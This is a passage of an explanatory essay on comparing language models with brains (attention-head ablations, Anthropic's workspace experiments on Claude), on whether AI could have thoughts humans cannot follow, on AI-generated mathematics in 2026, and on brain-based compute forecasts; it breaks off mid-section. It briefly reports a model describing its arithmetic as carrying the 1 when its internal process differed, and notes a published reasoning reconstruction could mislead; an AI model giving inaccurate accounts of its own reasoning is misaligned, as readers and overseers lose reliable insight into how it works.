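Suppose researchers recorded a child's brain activity and the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while both added the same pairs of numbers. The child adds digit by digit and carries, while the model represents the numbers as positions on circles and combines those positions. Both must represent the total to state it, so a regression could find the total in the model's activity and use it to predict the child's brain activity. The predictions might be accurate even though the child and the model solved the same problem by steps with almost nothing in common, which Marr would call different algorithms.

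A regression can also pick out information that a network contains but never uses. Knowing the machinery in detail doesn't solve this problem by itself. He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* wasn't enough to explain its behavior.

Researchers can learn more by changing something inside the system and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one of the two paths that Anthropic found seems to work out the last digit. Researchers could replace the activity that represents "ends in 5" with the activity for "ends in 8". If the model then answered 98, that would show that the path supplies the last digit. If it still answered 95, the activity would be only a by-product. The model's own explanation wouldn't settle the question, because it described carrying the 1, which doesn't match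 the paths that Anthropic found.

### Seventeen models and a pattern puzzle

Researchers have directly tested whether the parts of a model that most resemble brain activity are the parts it needs. The brain recordings come from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five adults solved puzzles while wearing an EEG cap, which measures electrical activity through the scalp, and a camera tracked their eyes. Each puzzle showed seven icons in one of eight patterns, and the person had to choose the eighth icon. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the answer is B. Language models solved the same puzzles with words in place of icons.

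People got 82% of the puzzles right, and the best three of the eight models got between 75% and 82%. The researchers then compared the models' activity with signals from the front of people's heads after each time their eyes moved to a new icon. The average correlation was 0.21, but a correlation at least that high would occur 12% to 20% of the time if there were no real similarity, so the result could be due to chance. The researchers called it preliminary evidence of principles that brains and AI share.

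In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to study individual attention heads in 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each layer of an LLM contains many attention heads, and each head weights the earlier text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads. The researchers gave every head three scores.

The brain score compares differences between patterns. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, and for each pair the researchers measured how much the brain's responses differed and how much the head's outputs differed. A head scored highly if the pairs with the most different brain responses also had the most different outputs.

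To measure a head's effect score, the researchers scrambled the examples and the puzzle to remove any pattern, restored that head's normal output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. A head had a high concept score if it represented the same pattern in the same way whether the puzzle used English words, German words or symbols.

Heads with high brain scores were no more likely than others to have high effect scores, and the average rank correlation between the two was 0.017. The researchers then switched off more and more heads, starting at the top of each ranking, and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of heads at random. In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off the 125 heads with the highest effect scores, 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off the heads with the highest brain scores did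 about as much damage as switching off heads at random.

The table shows the averages for all 17 models. The loss is the largest drop in accuracy beyond the drop from random removal.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Clearest code for the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |
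| Most attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Most attention to the odd symbol | no more than 0.3 | – |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing heads at random in 15 of the 17 models. But the brain-like heads mattered much less than the heads the researchers had chosen for their effect on the answer.

The last two rows describe two types of head. Pinier and colleagues found them among the most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, then looked for them in the other models. "Novelty heads" attend to a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and "repetition heads" attend to the repeated symbols. In all 17 models, novelty heads attended to the symbols that people looked at longest. Yet the models barely needed these heads. When the researchers removed 30% of all heads, starting with the most novelty-like, accuracy was 14 points higher than when they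 removed the same share at random.

Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points, but later heads still contained enough information to identify the pattern every time. This contradicts the claim in ETV Bharat's press report of the study, *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026), that these repetition heads help build an abstract sense of the pattern.

The brain scores are based on 28 comparisons between patterns, calculated from a single average over all the volunteers. The earlier correlation might have been due to chance, so a ranking of heads by similarity to those recordings could be largely random. A random ranking would weaken any link with performance, and better recordings might identify more important heads. Removing some heads may also have had little effect because other heads do the same job.

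The finding about eye movements is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the EEG signal. It isn't clear why people looked at the odd symbol, though, because it is also the right answer in five of the eight patterns, and the match between people and models came mostly from those five. Whatever the reason, a part of a model can attend to what a person attends to and still contribute almost nothing to the solution.

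### When similarity does matter

Other interventions have linked similarity to the brain with ability, mostly in language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment in which researchers took a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network and used it to search 18 language models for units that respond specifically to language. Switching off those units damaged the models' language ability far more than switching off random units did. The units also matched the brain's language network better than random ones.

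In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained models to lose their similarity to brain recordings while still predicting text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic ability than control models that kept the similarity, so some of what brains and models have in common is useful. But the two could still process it differently, because recordings of people following language contain information about language, and training that removes this information would make a model worse at language whatever procedure it used.

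Researchers have also intervened on human brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that a predictor built on a GPT model could pick sentences that strongly activated or suppressed the language network in new volunteers. Success with newly chosen sentences is much less likely to be an accident than a good fit to old recordings. But the responses depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed the sentences were, so a model could predict them well by tracking those two properties.

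Pinier and colleagues think their results are compatible with Merlin and Toneva's findings and with the findings on language units. Language units may matter for language without matching the EEG signals from a pattern puzzle. Another test would be whether removing part of a model makes its answers less humanlike as well as less accurate. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) measures both effects when it switches off heads that respond to a problem's content or to its abstract form.

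### A workspace inside Claude

Interventions can also test whether a network is organised in a particular way. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of the brain, many specialised systems work in parallel and mostly independently. On this account, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, which the other systems can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, presents evidence that Claude has something similar. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

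The researchers looked for internal activity that Claude could put into words. They calculated how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, from which the model's next word follows:

J = average of (change at the last layer / change at this layer)

They averaged across 1,000 texts and across later positions in each text to find activity that makes a word more likely in general, not just in one sentence. The result, which they call the J-lens after the Jacobian, a mathematical object, links each word in Claude's vocabulary to a pattern of activity. Together, these patterns make up the J-space.

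When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered "soccer". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, points out that this is only a correlation, and that the pattern might track Claude's choice without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. So the researchers replaced the "soccer" pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", and Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

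The researchers did the same with reasoning. They asked Claude how many legs an animal that spins webs has, which requires identifying the animal first. The pattern for "spider" became active even though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the right ones for China, so the four calculations evidently used one shared representation.

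Much of what Claude does doesn't need the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. Similarly, people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, but need to concentrate to work through an unfamiliar problem.

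These experiments are much better evidence of a shared form of organisation than a correlation with brain recordings would be, because they show what the activity does. One weakness is that the J-lens finds patterns linked to words, so it is hardly surprising that Claude can report them. The more important discovery is that the same patterns also carry its reasoning. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. Anthropic was studying its own model, though it has released code so that others can repeat the analysis on open models. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory for the brain, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

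The mechanism also differs from the brain's. In global workspace theory, specialised systems compete to enter the workspace, and the winning information spreads suddenly and keeps circulating through loops of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate systems in Claude, and only some sign of competition. Information passes through Claude's layers once for each token, without loops. The J-space also holds a few dozen concepts at a time, while people can keep only about four items in working memory, though it isn't clear that a concept in Claude is comparable to an item in a person's memory. Claude and the brain may both separate deliberate reasoning from automatic processing, but in different ways and with different limits.

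## Could an AI have thoughts that no human can follow?

If Claude really can keep a few dozen concepts active at once while people manage about four, a machine might have some thoughts that involve too many concepts for a person to hold in mind at once. People often fail to follow a thought because they lack the background or the time. The disputed claim is that a machine could have thoughts no human could ever follow, however good the explanation. How plausible this is depends partly on how general human intelligence is.

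### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human minds are highly specialised and only seem general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, where playing well means searching a branching tree of possible moves. He said people lack the speed and memory to do this.

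Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal intelligence would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" to mean that a system could learn anything computable (anything a program could work out), given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that every real system has to specialise to some extent, but thought that brains and large AI models come close to this kind of generality. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

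Both men drew on mathematics. LeCun's view fits the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about learning, while Hassabis appealed to Turing's proof that one machine can run any program.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no search method does better on average than any other if every possible problem is equally likely. A similar result holds for learning.

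Suppose there are four closed boxes, each containing a red or a blue ball. You open three and guess the colour in the fourth. There are 16 possible arrangements. If the first three balls are red, the fourth is red in one arrangement and blue in another, and the same is true for any other combination of three. Every rule for guessing is therefore right in 8 of the 16 arrangements.

Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes uses a single colour half of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other 14 arrangements. If you guess the colour you have seen most often, your chance of being right is

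1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 6/14 ≈ 71%

If you guess the colour you have seen least often, you will be right only 29% of the time. The first rule is better because it suits the way this person fills boxes.

A learner therefore needs assumptions that fit its problems, and Guerzhoy called these assumptions inductive bias. This applies to both machines and people, so the theorem can't show that AI has an advantage. It also leaves open how much of the real world one set of assumptions can cover, because the world doesn't contain every possible problem in equal numbers. But the theorem gives a reason to expect that two learners with different assumptions will find different things easy.

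### A machine that can run any program

Turing's proof dates from 1936 and assumes that the machine has enough memory. Since a person with enough paper can also carry out any program, anyone could in theory run Llama-3.1-8B by hand. For each token it produces, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 8 billion weights. At ten seconds a step, that takes

16,000,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 5,000 years

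for one word or piece of a word. At the end, the person might still have no idea what the text was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Being able to carry out any program doesn't mean being able to understand what it does.

Hassabis also claimed more than Turing had proved, because learning means finding a program and not just running one. No program can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a computer can generate a sequence that the program gets wrong at every digit, however many earlier digits it is given. The computer runs the program at each point and writes down the opposite of its prediction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type in 1963.

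Every AI has a sequence of this sort that it can't learn to predict, and so does the human mind if it works like a program. A program that contained a copy of another could predict the other's sequence perfectly, though it would have an unlearnable sequence of its own. So one mind can learn something that another can't. But there is no reason to expect nature to produce sequences that defeat one particular learner. The rule behind this one can also be stated in one sentence, so someone who could never have discovered it could still follow it once they were told.

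### Fitted to a body and a culture

LeCun and his co-authors develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required and that we mistake this for generality. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. They say Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult today to write a program that plays far better. Even if brains are roughly universal computers, they argue, finite memory and time let us represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots.

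The argument from possible functions is weaker than it sounds. A function that gives a yes or no answer for every setting of 20 switches covers about a million settings, so there are about 2 to the power of a million such functions. Fewer than one in 500 can be described in at least ten fewer binary digits than the full list of its answers. The rest contain almost no pattern to understand, and a machine could learn them only by memorising the list. People could therefore fail to understand nearly all possible functions and still understand every function that a cleverer mind would.

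François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, gave a different reason for doubting that human intelligence is general. In a 2017 essay on superintelligence, he argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He also thought that a person raised without human culture would show little of what we call intelligence, because most of it depends on language, tools and knowledge from earlier generations. In 2019, in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

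If Chollet is right, an AI that had learnt only from records of chemical reactions might form concepts that match nothing in human life. LLMs are less likely to be as foreign, since they learn from the culture he describes. People can also understand things their bodies didn't prepare them for. Bats find their way by listening for echoes, and though few people can do this well, people can understand how it works without having a bat's ears.

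### Can people understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can eventually understand anything that any mind, including an AI, could understand. He calls people universal explainers. In his view, a brain can carry out any computation, so another mind could be better only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using computers. He thinks that believing otherwise is, in effect, believing in the supernatural.

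DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, reached a similar view by thinking about languages. Some systems of communication can express only a few things, but once a language can express everything, a better one can only be more concise. DragonGod suspects that minds are similar. On this view, a superintelligent AI might solve problems far faster than people, but it wouldn't solve any that human civilisation could never solve.

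The difficulty with both arguments is their appeal to tools. A notebook or a computer can store a long explanation, but storing it doesn't make anyone understand how its parts fit together. Someone who forgets each part while looking up the next may confirm every step without understanding the whole. Deutsch could answer that people overcome this by inventing concepts that compress many parts into one, as a mathematician uses "prime number" without thinking through the definition each time. That often works, but he would need to show that it always does.

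In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view, using the term cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that we can, so McGinn saw no reason to think that humans can understand everything. His main example was how the brain produces consciousness. We observe experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining brains, and he argued that neither method could give us the concept that connects the two. McGinn thought the explanation was a natural one, so Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't apply to him.

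Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't understand the questions they are unable to answer, whereas we understand the question about consciousness quite well. His objection counts against McGinn's example more than against his general idea. As someone pointed out in reply to DragonGod, people wouldn't know they were missing a concept that they could neither express nor imagine. This also makes it hard to support the claim that such concepts exist, since nobody can produce an example.

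In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram, who developed the software Mathematica, tries to work out what we might be missing. He starts from the fact that some processes have shortcuts. To find the day of the week 1,000 days after a Monday, one can divide 1,000 by 7, get a remainder of 6 and answer Sunday, without counting through the days. He calls a process irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only general way to learn the result is to go through every step. He thinks the world is full of irreducible processes but that each contains endless "pockets" where shortcuts exist. On this account, a concept is a shortcut that a mind has found.

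Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. Wolfram expects a bigger brain to handle many more concepts, keep more of them in mind at once and build further layers of abstraction on top of them. He gives the example of small four-rotor drones, which people never managed to fly until computers took over most of the control, because there was too much to adjust at once. We might follow a conversation between larger minds only as well as a dog follows a discussion of philosophy, catching an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

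But much of what Wolfram says supports Deutsch. In his experience, most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he understands them. Some programming ideas that seemed obscure when he began are now familiar, and he says learning them takes education, not a bigger brain. He also expects that a larger mind could give us at least a rough account of its thoughts. His best candidate for something we can't grasp is combinators, a notation that can express any computation without numbers or variables. But he suspects it is beyond all brain-like systems, including larger ones. If so, it wouldn't be an example of something that AI can grasp and we can't.

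### Are we chimpanzees to an AI?

People often argue that AI could be incomprehensible to us by comparing us with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't understand algebra, and perhaps an AI will be as far above us as we are above them. By Bartha's standard, the analogy is good only if whatever separates us from chimpanzees could also separate an AI from us.

DragonGod thinks an AI couldn't have thoughts that no human can follow. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to learn anything, and there is no second threshold to cross. In reply, someone asked which part of this argument a chimpanzee couldn't have made when comparing itself to an ant, shortly before humans took over the world. This objection shows only that a creature could be wrong in feeling that it had reached the top.

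Another reply was to ask at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. It would be odd if someone with an IQ of 90 could never understand quantum physics while someone with an IQ of 100 only needed enough time. If there is no sharp boundary among people, universality is probably a matter of degree, and an AI might have more of it than any human. A third argument was that our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were intelligent enough, so we are probably close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. Much greater intelligence may therefore be possible, though this doesn't show whether minds that had it could explain their thoughts to us.

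People disagree about what separates us from chimpanzees. One commenter suspected that chimpanzees lack only time, working memory and a cooperative culture, while DragonGod doubted that anyone could teach an average chimpanzee mathematics. If we just have more of the same abilities, an AI with more still could be a similar distance above us. If the difference is language, the comparison with AI is much weaker, because we already have language and an LLM can use ours. Nobody has been able to put algebra into terms a chimpanzee could learn from, but an AI could give us definitions, diagrams and exercises.

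Another commenter compared a medieval lord with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord doesn't understand gunpowder, but he could learn the recipe in an afternoon. Many differences that look like a gap between kinds of mind are really differences in knowledge, and the way to find out is to try teaching.

### When more becomes different

A difference in degree can have the same effect as a difference in kind. LeCun (2026) asks whether AI could model cells and other systems "too complex for a single human to understand". Suppose that a process in a cell involves 100 types of molecule, and that a biologist needs one minute to judge whether a given group of them acts together. There are 4,950 pairs, which would take about two working weeks. If the molecules act in groups of ten, the number of possible groups is

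100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 17 trillion

At a minute per group, the biologist would need about 33 million years. No single group is hard to understand, and Deutsch would be right that the task is possible in principle. But a machine that checked a billion groups a second would finish in under five hours. For groups of 20, even the machine would need about 17,000 years.

So the machine can solve some problems by this method that the biologist can't, though harder problems will defeat the machine too. The biologist may still be able to understand the result. If the machine reports that one particular group of ten controls the process, anyone can check that group in a minute. The finding is beyond human understanding only if understanding it requires considering millions of groups at once.

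DragonGod eventually accepted that an AI able to think many thoughts at once and combine them might have a "qualitatively huge" advantage. Several people replied that it hardly matters in practice whether the advantage is called qualitative. That is true if the concern is who would win a conflict. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a machine's answer, because they need to know whether they could follow the reasons with enough effort.

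### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in the chess version of AlphaZero that people don't have, and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero learnt by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers still found many human chess concepts in its internal activity.

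When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers compared its network's activity along the preferred line with its activity along worse ones, and searched for a pattern v that satisfied

v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in the worse line)

at each move. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, so the left side is large when the pattern is strongly present. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and then filtered the candidates twice. First, they kept those that helped another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. Then they kept those that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed a further 27% of the candidates.

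Four of the world's best grandmasters took part. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
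|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking an enemy pawn to advance, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour left the enemy king exposed because the pawn had advanced. In one continuation, this makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to trade its queen for two lesser pieces four moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and correctly explained what it achieved. The players described other ideas as "not natural" or hard to spot. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero mostly combines familiar ideas in ways that human principles discourage, because people have fixed expectations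 about which ideas suit which positions.

The players' total score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the first player accounts for nearly half of the total gain. No comparison group attempted both sets without the lessons, so the second set may simply have been easier. In the final round, though, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so they may have learnt more than their scores show. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

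The study shows that people can learn some machine discoveries, but it can't show that they can learn all of them. The researchers discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to another AI system, and any AlphaZero ideas that no human could follow were probably among those. The pupils were also grandmasters, so nearly everyone else may be unable to follow even the ideas they learned.

### The mathematics of 2026

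Mathematics is a harder test, because AI systems now produce new results faster than people can read them. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI tried all ten, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

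In August OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People at OpenAI helped write up the results and translate them into Lean, but the company states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the mathematical arguments came from the model.

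Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and include claims about some of the best-known problems in mathematics. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human this "would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

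Experts haven't yet confirmed most of these claims. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of review. By 7 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

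Mathematicians have mostly complained about how much there is to read and what the work means for the purpose of mathematics. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened that purpose. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of over 700 files at once a show of power, not scholarship, and urged a return to science centred on human understanding. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, researchers now have to work out the reasoning behind the proofs as well as check whether they are correct.

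None of these reactions describes a proof that experts studied at length and found impossible to follow. If a specialist needed a month for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 60 years. That is far too long for one person, but the world's mathematicians could manage it by dividing the work. So far, the obstacle seems to be quantity, as it was for the biologist.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

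Add up the odd numbers from 1 and you always get a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One way to prove this is to check that each new odd number takes the total from one square to the next:

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Lean can confirm this immediately, and so can a pupil who knows some algebra, perhaps without seeing why it is true. The same proof can be shown with dots. To turn a 3 by 3 square of dots into a 4 by 4 square, you add a row along one side, a column along another and a dot in the corner, which is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dots, the next odd number. The proof hasn't changed, but most people would say that they now understand it. They could also use the idea elsewhere, for example to work out what to add to a cube to make the next larger one.

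A proof in Lean therefore lets people trust a result without understanding it. Programmers can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and the ten proofs from August contained no such marks. But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what mathematicians meant. With Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 5 equals 0, so a carelessly written theorem may be true for the wrong reason. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

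A written proof also doesn't show how its author found it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's original reasoning for the August results private and published the model's reconstruction of how it reached each proof. That reconstruction could be misleading, since Anthropic's model said it carried the 1 when it had added in a different way. But human mathematicians also leave false starts out of their papers, and readers can understand a proof without knowing how it was found.

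Some correct proofs may contain nothing to understand beyond the steps. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their computer proof took up 200 terabytes, mostly because it had to rule out so many cases. Each step is simple, but a person reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to finish it. Other programs can check the proof, but nobody can explain why the limit is 7,825.

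There may be no reason shorter than the list of cases, and then even a superintelligent AI would have only that list. If there is a reason that fits on a page, people could learn it from a machine, as the grandmasters seem to have learnt from AlphaZero. A thought that no human could follow would need an explanation between these extremes, too long or too tangled for any person but manageable for a machine. Wolfram's account makes it plausible that such explanations exist. Mathematicians could look for one by letting specialists study a proof that Lean has accepted for as long as they want, then asking them to use its central idea on a new problem. If the specialists could confirm every line but not use the idea, while an AI could use it, that would be the best evidence yet of a thought that no human can follow.

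## How well has the brain served as a guide to AI progress?

Most forecasters who base their predictions on the brain use it as a measure of computing power. They estimate how many operations it performs each second, then work out when computers will perform as many. People have made such forecasts since at least the 1980s, so some of the predicted dates have already passed.

### Scaling up from the retina

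The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it better than most of the brain, and engineers had written robot-vision programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that the retina detects edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals about one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

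1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had estimated 10¹³ and expected human-level AI on supercomputers by about 2010.

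Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 1/30 of the computing power he estimated for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/30 is simply the number that makes the estimates agree. Chess programs on phones now play better than Deep Blue did, so the computing power needed to play at champion level depends heavily on the program.

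The step from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. Moravec scaled up by size, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions a second. The retina also does more than find edges. For instance, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Based on neural networks that predict the firing of its cells, the retina may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and scaling these figures up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Estimates from the retina method therefore range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

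### Counting signals between neurons

Those higher figures come from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He compared four methods and put most weight on one that counts signals between neurons. Whenever a neuron fires, its signal reaches many synapses, the connections to other neurons:

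10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 firings per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

He assumed that modeling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one signal per second and each signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations per second. He also considered the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires, and 100 to a million operations per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range.

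Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do everything a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The estimate depends on which details of a neuron one can leave out, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Scaling up one detailed model of a single neuron to the whole brain would give 10²¹ operations a second.

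Even a correct count of the brain's computations wouldn't give the minimum needed to match its abilities. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough, though a better design might need fewer.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A chip that cost about $10,000 that year could perform 10¹⁴, so ten of them would have reached that figure for about $100,000. Nobody could have built a humanlike mind with them, because nobody had the software. Developers now get software by training a network, which takes far more computation than running it once. The report gives the example of an image network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

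### From computing power to dates

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made the estimate in a 2020 draft report and discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021).

She first estimated how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, lists her six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32, which is about a billion seconds:

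10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra's central figure for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, most of it in tiny worms, and comes to about 10⁴¹. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

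The other three anchors concern a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before the training algorithm can tell whether a change has helped:

training cost = operations per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

If a network is ten times less efficient than a brain, it would need 10¹⁶ operations a second. With 10¹³ trials, training would take 10²⁹ operations if each trial lasts one second, 10³⁴ if it lasts a day (about 10⁵ seconds), and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it lasts a year.

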